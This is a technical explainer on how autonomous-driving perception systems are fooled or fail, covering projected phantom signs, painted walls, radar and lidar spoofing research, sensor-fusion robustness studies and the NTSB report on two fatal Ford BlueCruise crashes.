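Depth measurements can also catch a sign whose size or shape is wrong. Regulations fix the dimensions of road signs, so a camera can estimate the distance to a sign more accurately than the distance to a person. If a stop sign should be 75 centimetres wide but its image on a screen is only 25 centimetres wide, the camera will place it three times as far away as the depth sensor does. A lidar could also detect a wide rectangular panel where the camera reports a small octagon on a post. Neither check would catch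 a full-size sign of the right shape in the wrong place.

To check the message itself, the car needs another source, such as a map of sign locations. But maps go out of date, and a genuine temporary sign at roadworks may be missing from them. Signs and traffic lights could also broadcast their messages by radio. Nassi and colleagues expected communication between vehicles and their surroundings to reduce opportunities for deception but not eliminate them.

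*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), the first large-scale test of physical attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems, found that these systems commonly keep a detected sign in memory until the car passes it. This makes a real sign harder to hide, because the system needs to detect it only once. The system would presumably keep a false sign in memory too, so the car should check a sign before storing it.

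### A wall painted as open road

A camera can also mistake a solid obstacle for empty space. In March 2025, Mark Rober, a YouTuber and former NASA engineer, had a foam wall painted to look like the road behind it and drove a Tesla Model Y towards it on Autopilot. Popular Science's *Man tests if Tesla on Autopilot will slam through foam wall* reported that the car drove through it at 40 mph. A Lexus prototype with lidar stopped before reaching the wall. The Car Guide's *Tesla’s Autopilot Fooled by Wile E. Coyote, Engineer Mark Rober* reported that the Lexus avoided a collision in all six of Rober's tests, while the Tesla also failed in fog and heavy rain.

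Tesla's supporters objected that Autopilot hadn't been on. Electrek's *Tesla fans expose Tesla’s own shadiness in attempt to defend Autopilot crash* concluded from the video that it was on and switched itself off a fraction of a second before the impact. According to NDTV, Rober told critics that it disengaged "17 frames before hitting the wall" without any use of the pedals. At 30 frames a second, that is just under 0.6 seconds, or about 10 metres at 40 mph. Hard braking from that speed takes about 20 metres, so it was already too late to stop when Autopilot disengaged. The disengagement can't explain why the car hadn't braked earlier, and the car's emergency braking didn't intervene either.

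Other objections are stronger. *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla's FSD With A Fake Wall* (Dnistran, 2025) notes that critics questioned the multiple takes and the presence of a car supplied by Luminar, a lidar maker. Rober had also tested Autopilot rather than Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving. The two cars differed in far more than lidar, so the test was a demonstration rather than a controlled comparison.

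Another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, repeated the wall test within days using Full Self-Driving. An older Model Y failed to stop on every attempt, and the driver had to brake. Futurism quotes Paul as saying the car detected the wall only when almost touching it. A newer Cybertruck stopped by itself every time. Neither car used radar or lidar, so cameras alone can be enough to detect such a wall. The Cybertruck had better cameras, a newer computer and newer software, and the test can't show which of these explains the different result.

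A moving camera can help distinguish a real scene from a painted one by how quickly the image grows. The image of a stationary object ahead grows at a rate equal to the car's speed divided by the distance to the object. At 40 mph, or 18 metres per second, a real hill 400 metres away grows by about 4.5% a second. A hill painted on a wall 40 metres away grows by 45% a second, as fast as the road painted below it. Measuring this growth requires a sequence of frames. Whether the Cybertruck's software uses this cue isn't public.

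Painted walls are rarely a problem in traffic, as both Dnistran and the car website The Autopian point out, but missing a solid object because it blends into the background is a real danger. The WIRED article recalls a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla confused the white side of a truck with a bright sky.

### Whether radar would have detected the wall

The Autopian argues that almost any car without lidar would have done just as badly. For a car with radar, that depends largely on the wall's material. When a radio wave meets a flat surface head-on, the share of its power that the surface reflects is

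$$\Gamma=\left(\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon}-1}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}+1}\right)^2$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the material's relative permittivity, a measure of how strongly it responds to an electric field. Air has a value of almost exactly 1. Polystyrene foam is mostly air and has a value of about 1.03, so its surface reflects roughly 0.005% of the power. Concrete, at about 5, reflects about 15%, or more than 2,500 times as much.

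The foam wall might still have been detectable, because a large flat wall facing the radar reflects like a mirror. Engineers express an echo's strength as a radar cross-section, the area of a standard reflector that would return the same echo. For a large, perfectly reflecting wall at distance $R$, it is $\pi R^2$, or about 5,000 square metres at 40 metres. Multiplying by the foam's 0.005% reflectivity gives around 0.3 square metres, similar to a pedestrian's cross-section. The wave reflected from the back of the foam could strengthen this echo or cancel it. Paint, moisture and a frame could also strengthen the echo. Turning the wall by more than a few degrees could send the main reflection past the radar.

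A radar might therefore have received a weak echo or none. A strong echo might not have stopped the car either, because many systems discard returns from objects they have never detected moving. A car that brakes only when its camera also detects an obstacle wouldn't have braked, because the camera detected open road. To prevent braking for a projected pedestrian, the depth sensor has to be able to overrule the camera's detection, but to stop the car before a painted wall, it has to be able to start the braking by itself. This is riskier with radar, because bridges and signs also return echoes.

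Rober's test therefore can't show how well a radar would detect a real wall. Concrete would return a far stronger echo, although the software would still have to act on it. A truck was holding up Paul's wall, so if the panel let radio waves through, a radar would probably have received a strong echo from the truck.

### Finding false signs with a camera

Since an echo can't authenticate a sign, Nassi and colleagues looked for evidence in the camera image itself. Their system, GhostBusters, checks each sign that the car's detector reports. Four small neural networks examine different aspects:

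- **Context:** whether a sign makes sense in that place, judged from the surroundings with the sign itself masked out.
- **Surface:** whether the sign's colours and texture look like a real sign, or have bricks or leaves showing through.
- **Light:** whether the sign is unusually bright.
- **Depth:** how the sign and its surroundings move between frames, which indicates how far away they are.

A fifth network combines the results. At least one of the first four networks disagreed with the rest on 90% of the test images, so they were using different information. The first version, from January 2020, had no depth network.

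The researchers collected nighttime images of real signs on city streets and of signs projected onto nine surfaces. They trained the system on 20,432 images and tested it on another 5,108. It caught 99.4% of the fakes without rejecting any real signs. A single network trained for the same task caught 97.6% at the same false alarm rate, so dividing the task cut missed fakes by three quarters. Each check took 1.2 milliseconds on a powerful graphics processor, which is fast enough for a car with similar hardware.

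Finding no false alarms in this test doesn't rule out an error rate high enough to matter on the road. The researchers don't report how many of the test images were real. If half were, there were about 2,550 real signs, and the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.12% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, a car that passed 100 signs a day would reject a real one about every eight days, and the sign might be a stop sign. Many of the images were probably also similar, because they came from video of the same drives, so the test is less informative than its size suggests.

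The test also covered only projected signs at night. It didn't cover pedestrians, daylight, printed pictures or signs on a screen, even though an image on a screen had made the newer Tesla stop. Brightness helps identify a projection, but it may not expose a printed fake, which emits no light, and it could make a genuine electronic speed-limit sign look fake. The researchers acknowledge that the depth network is weak on signs in particular, because a real sign is as flat as a projected one. The other three networks have to make up for this.

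Two more detectors of false images, PhaDe and DeGhost, followed in 2024, and both cite *Phantom of the ADAS*. More recent work has focused on estimating distance, which matters more for painted walls and pictures of pedestrians than for signs.

### Better distance estimates from cameras

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*, tested whether a second camera helps. A point shifts sideways between the views of two cameras placed side by side, and nearer points shift more. The shift in pixels is

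$$d=\frac{Bf}{Z}$$

where $B$ is the spacing of the cameras, $f$ their focal length in pixels and $Z$ the distance. With cameras 20 centimetres apart and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, everything on a wall 40 metres away shifts by 5 pixels. A point on a real road 200 metres away shifts by only 1 pixel, so a painted road gives itself away.

The researchers photographed pictures, screens and painted surfaces in 72 real scenes and measured the true distances with a lidar-based camera. They counted a pixel as badly wrong if its estimated shift was off by more than 5 pixels. Networks that use a single image got between 31% and 82% of the pixels in these areas badly wrong. Most methods that compare two cameras got about 3% badly wrong, and the worst got 6.5%. The difference is large, but the scenes were mostly indoors and at close range, so the percentages don't carry over to a road.

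Depth estimates from two cameras can be wrong on glass and mirrors, which show different things from different angles. On another set of images, one of the better two-camera methods got the depth badly wrong for 47% of pixels on transparent surfaces, compared with 9% elsewhere. Yao and colleagues reduced the figure for transparent surfaces to 36% by adding a model trained on images and text to select which depth estimate to rely on in each part of the picture.

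Retraining can also improve depth estimates from a single camera. In *The 3D Mirage*, Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2025) collected 468 photographs of street art, murals and large advertisements that appear three-dimensional. Every network they tested produced false shapes, and cropping out the surroundings could make the error much worse. A car has the same difficulty when another vehicle hides part of the scene. The researchers retrained one network to treat the painted areas as smooth surfaces while leaving its estimates elsewhere largely unchanged. On 47 scenes held back for testing, this cut their measure of false shape by 94%.

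On the images that Yao and colleagues had collected, the share of badly wrong pixels also fell, from 31% to 6.6%, close to the two-camera methods. The researchers had first corrected the overall scale, which a car would have to get right by itself.

This kind of retraining could also teach a network to ignore a real hazard that looks painted. Nguyen and colleagues checked that the retrained network kept most of its accuracy on ordinary scenes, but they haven't yet tested it on potholes, kerbs or speed bumps.

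## How fused perception performs when one sensor is corrupted

Better distance estimates make a camera less likely to need correcting, but they don't show whether radar would correct its errors. Researchers can test this by corrupting one sensor's data and measuring how much worse the combined result becomes. Zhou and colleagues did this in October 2026 with five research models that combine camera and radar data. Corrupted images made all five much worse, even though the radar data were still correct. Corrupted radar data made far less difference.

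### Five models and eleven kinds of corruption

Two of the models, RADIANT and CRN, detect objects. The other three, RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and a version of DORN with radar added, estimate a distance for every pixel. Zhou and colleagues used only models with public code, which ruled out early fusion. They class DORN as late fusion, but it combines the sensors' features rather than separate lists of objects.

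The data came from nuScenes, whose recording car carried six cameras and five radars. Of the camera images, the researchers altered only those from the front camera. Three of their eight image corruptions were ordinary blurs, like those from dust or dirt on the lens. Four were motion blurs, and the eighth magnified or shrank part of the picture, as an extra lens would. They corrupted the radar data by falsifying distances, adding false returns or removing real ones. They tested each corruption at three strengths and never corrupted both sensors at once.

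They scored the detectors by mean average precision, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. A detector that reports more doubtful objects usually gains recall and loses precision. If $p(r)$ is the precision at recall $r$, the average precision for one class of object is roughly

$$\text{AP}=\int_0^1 p(r)\,dr$$

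and the mean over all classes gives the final score, from 0 to 1. A detector that found half of the objects in every class and never reported a false one would score 0.5.

For the depth models, the main measure was the mean absolute error, the average difference between the estimated distance $\hat{d}_i$ and the true distance $d_i$ over $N$ pixels:

$$\text{MAE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\hat{d}_i-d_i\right|$$

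### Blur did far more damage than missing radar returns

Medium-strength vertical motion blur cut CRN's score by 24%, from 0.473 to 0.361. Removing 70% of the radar returns cut the score by only 3%, from 0.575 to 0.559. The same blur raised Cam&mmWave's average error from about 2 metres to 10, while removing 70% of the radar returns raised it by 5 centimetres.

| Model and measure | Clean (camera tests) | Medium vertical blur | Clean (radar tests) | 70% of radar returns removed | Radar distances wrong by 200% |
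|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT, precision score | 0.363 | 0.272 | 0.380 | 0.370 | 0.365 |
| CRN, precision score | 0.473 | 0.361 | 0.575 | 0.559 | 0.530 |
| RC-PDA, error | 0.83 m | 1.75 m | 0.88 m | 0.92 m | 1.07 m |
| Cam&mmWave, error | 2.04 m | 10.03 m | 2.04 m | 2.09 m | 2.31 m |
| DORN, error | 2.38 m | 8.26 m | 2.26 m | 2.31 m | 2.64 m |

Most clean scores differ between the camera and radar tests, so each result should be compared only with the clean score from the same tests. RC-PDA has two sets of camera results, and the table shows the set with lower errors.

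The last column is the most surprising. With a 200% error, the radar distance to an object 20 metres away is off by 40 metres. Yet CRN's average error in locating the objects it detected rose only from 0.416 to 0.453 metres. Adding 50% more returns, all false, lowered CRN's score only to 0.537.

Cam&mmWave's error was already 7.2 metres at the lowest strength of vertical blur, and going from medium to high strength added only 0.4 metres.

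The detectors' scores also stopped falling beyond a certain corruption strength. At the highest strength, seven of the eight image corruptions reduced RADIANT's score to between 0.270 and 0.272, and most of them reduced CRN's to around 0.355. Both scores are about a quarter below the models' clean scores. This is probably because the front images had become useless and the remaining score came from the five cameras that the researchers hadn't altered. If so, the average understates how badly the models did straight ahead, where they may have lost nearly all their detections despite having correct radar data.

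### Why correct radar data didn't help

Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models use each sensor. A camera image contains information at every pixel, while the radar in nuScenes returns only scattered points, so the models learn to rely mostly on the image. The detectors also discard radar returns that match no proposal from the image and give the rest a learned weight, which is low for doubtful ones, so most false returns never influence the result. The depth models use radar distances more directly, which is why bad radar data affected them somewhat more. An independent survey, *Progressive Bird's Eye View Perception for Safety-Critical Autonomous Driving* (2025), similarly calls CenterFusion "effective but image-dependent".

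The filtering that protects a model from bad radar data should also make it ignore good radar data that contradicts the camera. If the camera misses a truck, the truck's radar return matches no proposal, and the model treats it like a false return. This last step is an inference, because Zhou and colleagues never gave a model a clear but misleading image that correct radar data contradicted. Their camera tests support the inference, since the errors multiplied even though the radar was right throughout.

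However, these models do use radar. *RCBEVDet* (2024) describes another camera-radar detector and compares it with CRN when radar inputs are missing. In three tests, CRN's score for cars fell by 4.5, 11.8 and 25.0 points out of 100, and RCBEVDet's fell by 0.9, 6.4 and 10.4. These losses are much larger than Zhou and colleagues found, perhaps because their test removed 70% of the radar points, which still leaves many objects with a return or two. So radar can matter a lot to the accuracy of a model like CRN even if it can't override the camera.

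The study is limited as evidence about cross-checking because it didn't test flat objects, such as a picture of a pedestrian. Such a picture is sharp and convincing, whereas a blurred image contains less information. The study also used sparse, older radar and research models rather than the software in any production car. The researchers altered recorded data, so they didn't test whether a car would brake.

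In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues tested fusion in conditions closer to real driving. They simulated faults such as a cracked lens or a misaligned lidar in Baidu Apollo, an industrial driverless-car system that combines camera and lidar. They ran each scenario with and without the fault so that they could attribute safety violations to it. More than 60% of the violations found in simulation also occurred in tests with a real vehicle. These results show that a sensor fault can change how a car drives despite fusion, though they don't directly cover radar.

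### Which sensor a model depends on

With better radar, the dependence can reverse. *Boosting Instance Awareness via Cross-View Correlation with 4D Radar and Camera* (2026) presents SIFormer, a detector for radars that also measure height, and tests it on the Delft recordings mentioned earlier. It also reports how SIFormer and two older models score when one sensor is missing, in mean average precision from 0 to 100.

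| Model | Camera and radar | Camera only | Radar only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIFormer | 63.3 | 17.2 | 46.2 |
| LXL | 56.4 | 1.8 | 41.7 |
| SGDet3D | 59.8 | 6.9 | 20.9 |
| Detector built for one sensor | – | 14.2 | 46.3 |

SIFormer lost 27% of its score without the camera and 73% without the radar. This reversal is partly due to the scoring. The Delft test counts a detection only if its box overlaps the real object enough in three dimensions, so a camera's distance errors lower the score more than they do on nuScenes.

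The bottom row shows another problem: with only one working sensor, a fused model can do much worse than a detector designed for that sensor alone. Without radar, LXL scored 1.8, while a camera-only detector scored 14.2. Without the camera, SGDet3D scored less than half as much as a radar-only detector. SIFormer avoided this problem and roughly matched or beat both single-sensor detectors.

Models that combine cameras with lidar tend to depend more on the lidar. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) found that every model it tested lost more accuracy from corrupted lidar data than from corrupted images. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) found that clean lidar data largely made up for a blocked camera. The camera therefore probably dominated in the study by Zhou and colleagues because camera data is detailed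 and radar data is sparse, and that dominance may weaken as cars get better radar.

### Training for a missing or damaged sensor

A model that has only ever seen two working sensors has no reason to learn how to manage with one. Designers can change this by removing sensors during training. Paek and Kong (2025), in *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space*, trained a detector with camera, lidar and radar on all seven possible combinations at once. The quantity that the training minimizes is a sum over these combinations:

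$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{s}\left(\mathcal{L}_{\text{class},s}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{box},s}\right)$$

The two terms measure errors in naming and locating objects when only the sensors in combination $s$ are available. The model also converts each sensor's features into a common form and learns how much weight to give each sensor in each small area of the road.

They tested it on K-Radar, a set of driving recordings that includes fog, rain, sleet and snow. With all three sensors, the model scored 79.3 for cars. A damaged camera reduced this to 77.6 and a damaged lidar to 58.9. Most production cars have no lidar, so the results without it are more relevant to them. Camera and radar together scored 52.7, against 47.3 for radar alone and 14.8 for the camera alone, so most of the combined score in this system came from radar. Training on every combination of sensors only partly explains the model's robustness,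 since the same model without that training still scored about 77.5 with all sensors working.

The order of training also matters. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) describes Grace-BEV, which learns to detect objects with cameras alone before it learns to add lidar. It improved three existing detectors on clean data and in all five kinds of sensor failure tested. When the researchers skipped the camera-only stage, the system did much worse without lidar. *SARFusion* (2026) keeps separate branches for camera, lidar and combined data, and chooses among them according to the scene.

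These methods require a new or retrained model, which is a drawback for cars already on the road. Dong, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection*, instead built a small module that carmakers could add to an existing camera-lidar detector without changing its design. The module raised accuracy modestly, by 4.4 points in low light and by 1.2% when camera images were missing.

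### Fog, rain and snow

Adding a camera can make detection worse in bad weather. In *RAF*, Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026) added a camera to two detectors that already combined lidar and radar, again using K-Radar. They sorted the recordings by how much of the image was obscured by snow, rain or fog. The camera helped both detectors when the image was clear, but it lowered the score of one, 3D-LRF, from 38.8 to 25.4 when the image was completely obscured.

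Their remedy is to estimate how reliable each part of the image is. The software gives each area a reliability $R$ between 0 and 1 and multiplies the camera's features $F$ accordingly:

$$F'=F\,\bigl(\alpha+(1-\alpha)R\bigr)$$

The researchers set $\alpha=0.2$, so an area with zero reliability keeps a fifth of its strength and a fully reliable area is unchanged. During training, the software learns to estimate reliability by comparing the camera's features with those from lidar and radar at the same place. With this method, 3D-LRF scored 38.4 on obscured images, almost the same as without a camera. On partly obscured images, its score rose from 73.0 to 74.5.

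Learning the weights only from the final detection results reduced the overall score of the other detector, L4DR, from 78.6 to 76.4, while direct training on reliability raised it to 82.0 in the complete system. A model apparently needs examples of clear and obscured images to learn when to give the camera less weight.

*RobuRCDet* (Yue, Lin and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem for camera and radar without lidar. Its detector adjusts the balance between the sensors according to its confidence in the camera. When Park and colleagues tested it on K-Radar, it scored 46.7 overall, compared with 41.5 for CRN. It did better than CRN in sleet (38.5 against 32.4) and heavy snow (45.1 against 40.4), about the same in rain, and worse in light snow (48.3 against 57.4). Both models scored higher in fog than in normal weather, but the recordings for each kind of weather come from different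 drives, so the scores are useful only for comparing models in the same weather.

In heavy snow, Paek and Kong's system scored 56.5 for detecting cars with radar alone and 57.2 with radar and camera. Combining the sensors worked about as well as using radar alone, but the camera could hardly have confirmed or rejected anything in those conditions.

Cars could also share their data. In *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera*, Yazgan, Hamdard and colleagues (2026) added height-measuring radar to a system in which several vehicles combine what they detect. They report strong gains in fog and rain. Most of the evidence comes from simulation, but they also tested the system on recordings from real trucks.

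In use, Park and colleagues' software judges the reliability of a camera image from the image alone. It can recognize snow on the lens, but it would probably rate the image as reliable when the camera system mistakes a sharp photograph of a pedestrian on a bus for a real person. To find that kind of error, software has to compare the camera's result with the radar's.

### Checking whether the sensors agree

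Zhou and colleagues propose such a comparison, though they haven't tested it. Much as in matching, they divide the difference between the two distance estimates by their combined uncertainty:

$$e=\frac{|d_c-d_r|}{\sigma_c+\sigma_r}$$

Suppose the camera places an object 20 metres away, with an uncertainty of 2 metres, and the radar measures 35 metres, with an uncertainty of 0.3 metres. The 15-metre difference is about 6.5 times the sum of the two uncertainties, which is too large to be a normal error. Software could then give less weight to the less reliable sensor or, if one sensor fails completely, switch to a result based only on the camera or mainly on the radar.

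This formula requires a radar return. An image of a pedestrian projected onto the road produces none, so there is no distance to compare. Zhou and colleagues also suggest comparing the space each sensor detects as occupied, which could expose the projection. But that comparison would often flag real pedestrians too, because radar misses so many of them.

A large disagreement also doesn't show which sensor is wrong. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing both readings with a prediction based on the previous moments. If a car ahead has stayed 30 metres away and the camera suddenly measures 18 while the radar still measures 30, the camera is probably at fault. This should work well for sudden faults, but probably less well for a poster or a painted wall, which misleads the camera from the moment it comes into view, so the camera's readings never depart from the prediction.

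In *Interventional Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception Systems*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues describe a more thorough way to find the fault, but it works only after the failure. They replace the output of each suspected part of the software with the correct output and see whether the failure disappears. On real faults in Autoware, an open-source driving system, the method had an average F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of over 95%. It requires accurate data about what was on the road, which is available from a simulator or a recorded log but not in a moving car.

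*Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures how much camera and lidar detectors disagree about each object and relates the disagreement to the object's attributes. *Synthesizing and Identifying Noise Levels in Autonomous Vehicle Camera Radar Datasets* (2025) aims to estimate how badly a camera or radar has deteriorated. Both could help designers replace a fixed rule with one that depends on the situation.

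In Duke University's *WARNING*, an article about misleading lidar data, the researcher Spencer Hallyburton said nobody had sufficiently validated software that decides whether lidar and a pair of cameras agree, or what a car should do if they don't. For cameras and radar, Zhou and colleagues still leave both questions to future work.

### Deceiving radar, ultrasonic and combined systems

A depth sensor is a weaker check if someone can deceive it too. Live Science's *MadRadar hack can make self-driving cars 'hallucinate' imaginary vehicles* reported that researchers had made a car's radar detect vehicles that didn't exist and miss real ones. They could also make a real car appear to swerve. In *MadRadar Triggers "Hallucinations" in Autonomous Vehicle Sensor Systems, Researchers Say*, Halfacree quotes Miroslav Pajic of Duke University as saying the team did this in real-world experiments "without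 knowing much about the targeted car's radar system".

If a car brakes only when its camera and radar agree, the greater danger is that it won't brake for a real vehicle hidden from the radar. Braking for a vehicle that isn't there becomes the greater danger when a report from either sensor is enough to trigger the brakes.

Attackers can deceive ultrasonic sensors too. At the DEF CON security conference in 2016, Yan, Xu and Liu reported that they had made the parking sensors of several cars, including a Tesla Model S, detect obstacles that weren't there or miss real ones. The main risk is in parking and other slow driving, because the sensors have a short range.

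Deceiving several sensors at once is harder than deceiving one, but researchers have done it. In *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (2024), Zhu, Miao and colleagues used two small objects to hide a vehicle continuously from a real test vehicle that combined lidar, camera and radar. They assumed the attacker knew the fusion software in full, which would be harder to achieve against a carmaker's secret system.

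Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, tested whether software would accept a false object that appeared in both camera and lidar data. They inserted matching data into 400 recorded scenes, and the software accepted the object in 85.5% of them (88% for vehicles and 83% for pedestrians). They simulated the false sensor data, so the experiment doesn't show how easily anyone could produce it on a road. The detector they used, PointPillars, was originally designed for lidar alone, so the false lidar data may account for much of the result.

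Researchers disagree about how much an attacker can achieve through the camera alone. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) reports that altered camera images could undermine models that combine camera and lidar, even though those models depend more on lidar. *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) reports that attacks on the camera alone had limited effect on systems with several sensors, and that the lidar was the critical part to protect. The two studies used different systems and assumed different attackers, so both results may be right. Neither study settles the question for systems that combine camera and radar, where the camera is often the dominant sensor.

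*What Would Trojans Do?* proposes two defences. One is a monitor that uses disagreements between the sensors to estimate whether something is wrong. The other keeps separate tracks for each sensor and combines them only afterwards, so false data from one sensor can't directly alter the other's track. This second defence is close to late fusion and still needs a good decision rule. Cheng and Cao's tracker keeps objects that only one sensor has detected. They found that it could follow an object on radar data when the camera failed, but that a false radar object also became a false person in the combined result.

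Comparing sensors can't expose an attack that gives them all the same false reading. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) acknowledges this weakness in its own system, which compares radio messages from other vehicles with what the car's sensors detect. It suggests adding hardware that can prove a sensor's data are unaltered, or more sensors that an attacker would have to deceive in a different way. The hardware would catch tampering between the sensor and the computer, but not a false echo or image that the sensor recorded faithfully. Zhu and colleagues propose measuring how much each sensor contributes to a fusion system's decisions, so that designers can find systems that depend on a single sensor before anyone exploits them.

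## Stopped vehicles missed by cars with both camera and radar

A car with both camera and radar can miss an obstacle even when no one is attacking its sensors. On each of two nights in early 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E equipped with both drove into a stationary vehicle at over 70 mph without braking. The two crashes killed three people. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report on them, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (HIR-26-02, March 2026), includes the output of a production car's fused perception system during the last two seconds before an impact, which carmakers rarely release.

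### The two crashes

Both cars were 2022 models using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free level 2 system, which the driver has to supervise constantly.

The first crash happened in San Antonio, Texas, at 9:48 pm on 24 February. The Ford was doing 74.7 mph in the centre lane of a motorway when it hit a stationary Honda CR-V and killed the Honda's driver. The road was straight, dry and lit, with a clear view of the Honda for about 400 metres, or 12 seconds. Another driver had swerved around the Honda shortly before. Neither that driver nor the Ford's driver remembered any lights on the Honda, but police video showed a hazard light flashing after the crash. A stretched bulb filament indicated that a brake or parking light had been on at impact.

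The second crash happened in Philadelphia at 3:16 am on 3 March, in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The Ford was going 72.4 mph when it hit a Hyundai Elantra whose driver had stopped behind a disabled Toyota Prius to help. The crash killed the Elantra's driver, who was getting out, and the Prius driver, who was standing beside the Elantra. The spot was between two street lights and got little direct light. Moments earlier, a Hyundai Genesis ahead of the Ford had swerved around the stopped cars.

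In neither crash did the Ford or its driver brake or steer away.

### What the Ford needed before it would brake

The Ford had a camera behind the windscreen, a mid-range radar in the middle of the front bumper and short-range radars at the corners. Three functions used these sensors to respond to vehicles ahead, and each required different evidence.

When a car was going faster than 65 mph, adaptive cruise control, which sets the speed in BlueCruise, ignored stationary vehicles that the sensors had never detected moving. Ford chose this rule because the car might mistake a sign or bridge for a stopped vehicle and brake in fast traffic. Both cars were going faster than 65 mph, so BlueCruise wouldn't have slowed down for the stopped vehicles even if it had detected them. The owner's manual didn't mention the rule.

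Automatic emergency braking had no such cut-off and, according to the manual, worked up to the car's top speed. But it needed the combined camera and radar data to reach the highest confidence level, 5 on a scale from 0 to 5. The collision warning had no set confidence threshold and could respond to radar alone, though only for moving objects.

Ford told the NTSB that it wouldn't expect the current generation of camera-radar braking systems to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake in conditions like these. The manual warned about vehicles without tail lights at night but not about stationary vehicles in general, so a driver would have been unlikely to learn of this limitation from it.

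### What the camera and radar reported

The NTSB can't tell whether the camera, the radar or the software that combined them was at fault in the San Antonio crash. The module that should have stored the sensor data recorded nothing about the crash, possibly because the impact cut its power. Two other modules recorded that the car never requested emergency braking, and the airbag module recorded that emergency braking was switched on. The NTSB takes this to mean that the system detected no hazard.

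In Philadelphia the module worked, and it recorded five times a second which vehicle the fused system classified as directly ahead. The second column below gives the approximate distance to the Elantra, calculated from the Ford's speed.

| Time before impact | True distance to the Elantra | What the fused system reported |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 and 1.8 s | 64 and 57 m | A moving vehicle 71 m ahead and about 5 m to the right |
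| 1.6 to 0.6 s | 51 to 19 m | No vehicle |
| 0.4 s | 13 m | A stationary vehicle 15 m ahead, confidence 0 |
| 0.2 s | 6 m | A stationary vehicle 8 m ahead, confidence 0 |
| Impact | 0 m | A stationary vehicle, confidence 0; collision warning requested |

The moving vehicle was probably the Genesis. For a full second after it left the Ford's path, the system reported an empty lane while the Ford travelled more than 30 metres towards the Elantra.

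The camera never reported a threat or a blockage. A still image it took one second before impact shows the Elantra about 30 metres away, with what looks like a person beside it. The camera had captured the car, but its software hadn't treated it as a hazard. The person couldn't have triggered the brakes, because the Ford's pedestrian detection worked only up to 50 mph.

The module stored no separate radar data. The camera had detected no threat, so the NTSB thinks the detection at 0.4 seconds most likely came from the radar. It also thinks the system may not have accepted a radar signal alone as grounds for emergency braking, which is how a rule requiring both sensors would work. By then, full braking from 15 metres away would have cut the impact speed by only about 8 mph.

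Earlier detection would have mattered far more. If the Ford had begun braking fully, at 7 metres per second squared, two seconds before impact, it would have hit the Elantra at about 24 mph. The Genesis may have hidden the Elantra at that point. During the next second, the radar may have received an echo that its software discarded, or the software may have placed the Elantra in the wrong lane, since the road curved to the right. The module kept only the final fused result, so its data can't be used to tell which explanation is correct.

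To close such gaps, the NTSB recommended that regulators require new cars with partial automation to record system availability, alerts and faults. No US rule currently requires this.

### The drivers' part and the system's part

The NTSB named the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause of each crash. In San Antonio, the driver was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. He looked at the road for at most 0.4 of the last five seconds, and later told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." In Philadelphia, the driver had an estimated blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the legal limit, and was probably using a phone.

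The Ford's driver monitoring system rated both drivers as attentive. Any glance at the road of at least 0.2 seconds reset its five-second distraction timer, and the system couldn't distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in the same line of sight.

The board named the system's inability to detect and respond to the stationary vehicle as a contributing factor in the San Antonio crash. For Philadelphia, it instead named the speeding and Ford's failure to link BlueCruise properly to its speed-limit function. It also concluded that at 45 mph the car would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or reduce the severity of the crash. In both cases, it thought the combination of a stationary vehicle, motorway speed and darkness was probably more than the Ford's warning and braking systems could handle.

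### How far ahead the car has to be sure

A speed of 74.7 mph is 33.4 metres per second. If the car reacts after a time $t$ and then brakes at a constant rate $a$, it stops after

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Braking at 7 metres per second squared, the Ford needs 79.7 metres to stop. If the software and brakes take half a second to respond, the car travels another 16.7 metres before braking begins. To avoid hitting the Honda, the software had to identify it with confidence as a stopped vehicle from about 96 metres away.

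At that distance, the car in the earlier camera example spans only 19 pixels. The Ford's module reported vehicles only within 150 metres. If the braking system was also limited to that range, it had only about 54 metres, or 1.6 seconds, to go from first detection to the highest confidence level.

Cruise control needs even more distance because it brakes gently. A car braking at 3 metres per second squared needs 186 metres to stop from 74.7 mph, which is beyond the 150-metre limit, and 141 metres from 65 mph, which is just within it. Ford told the NTSB that higher speeds require detection at longer range, where the system is more likely to select the wrong target. It didn't give stopping distance as the reason for its cut-off.

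Late braking still helps, because the energy of a crash rises with the square of the speed. The NTSB considered a car travelling at 74 mph that starts to brake 146 feet (44.5 metres) before a stationary vehicle. With very hard braking of 1 g, or 9.8 metres per second squared, the car hits the vehicle at about 39 mph. According to a study of US crash data that the NTSB cites, this reduces the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%. With braking of 7 metres per second squared, the impact speed would be about 50 mph.

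### Two different sensors, one difficult scene

The camera and radar can both miss a car standing unlit on a dark motorway. The camera has trouble recognizing the car in the dark, and the radar's software may discard its echo because it isn't moving. The two weaknesses are unrelated, but a single breakdown can expose both, since it stops the car and may put out its lights.

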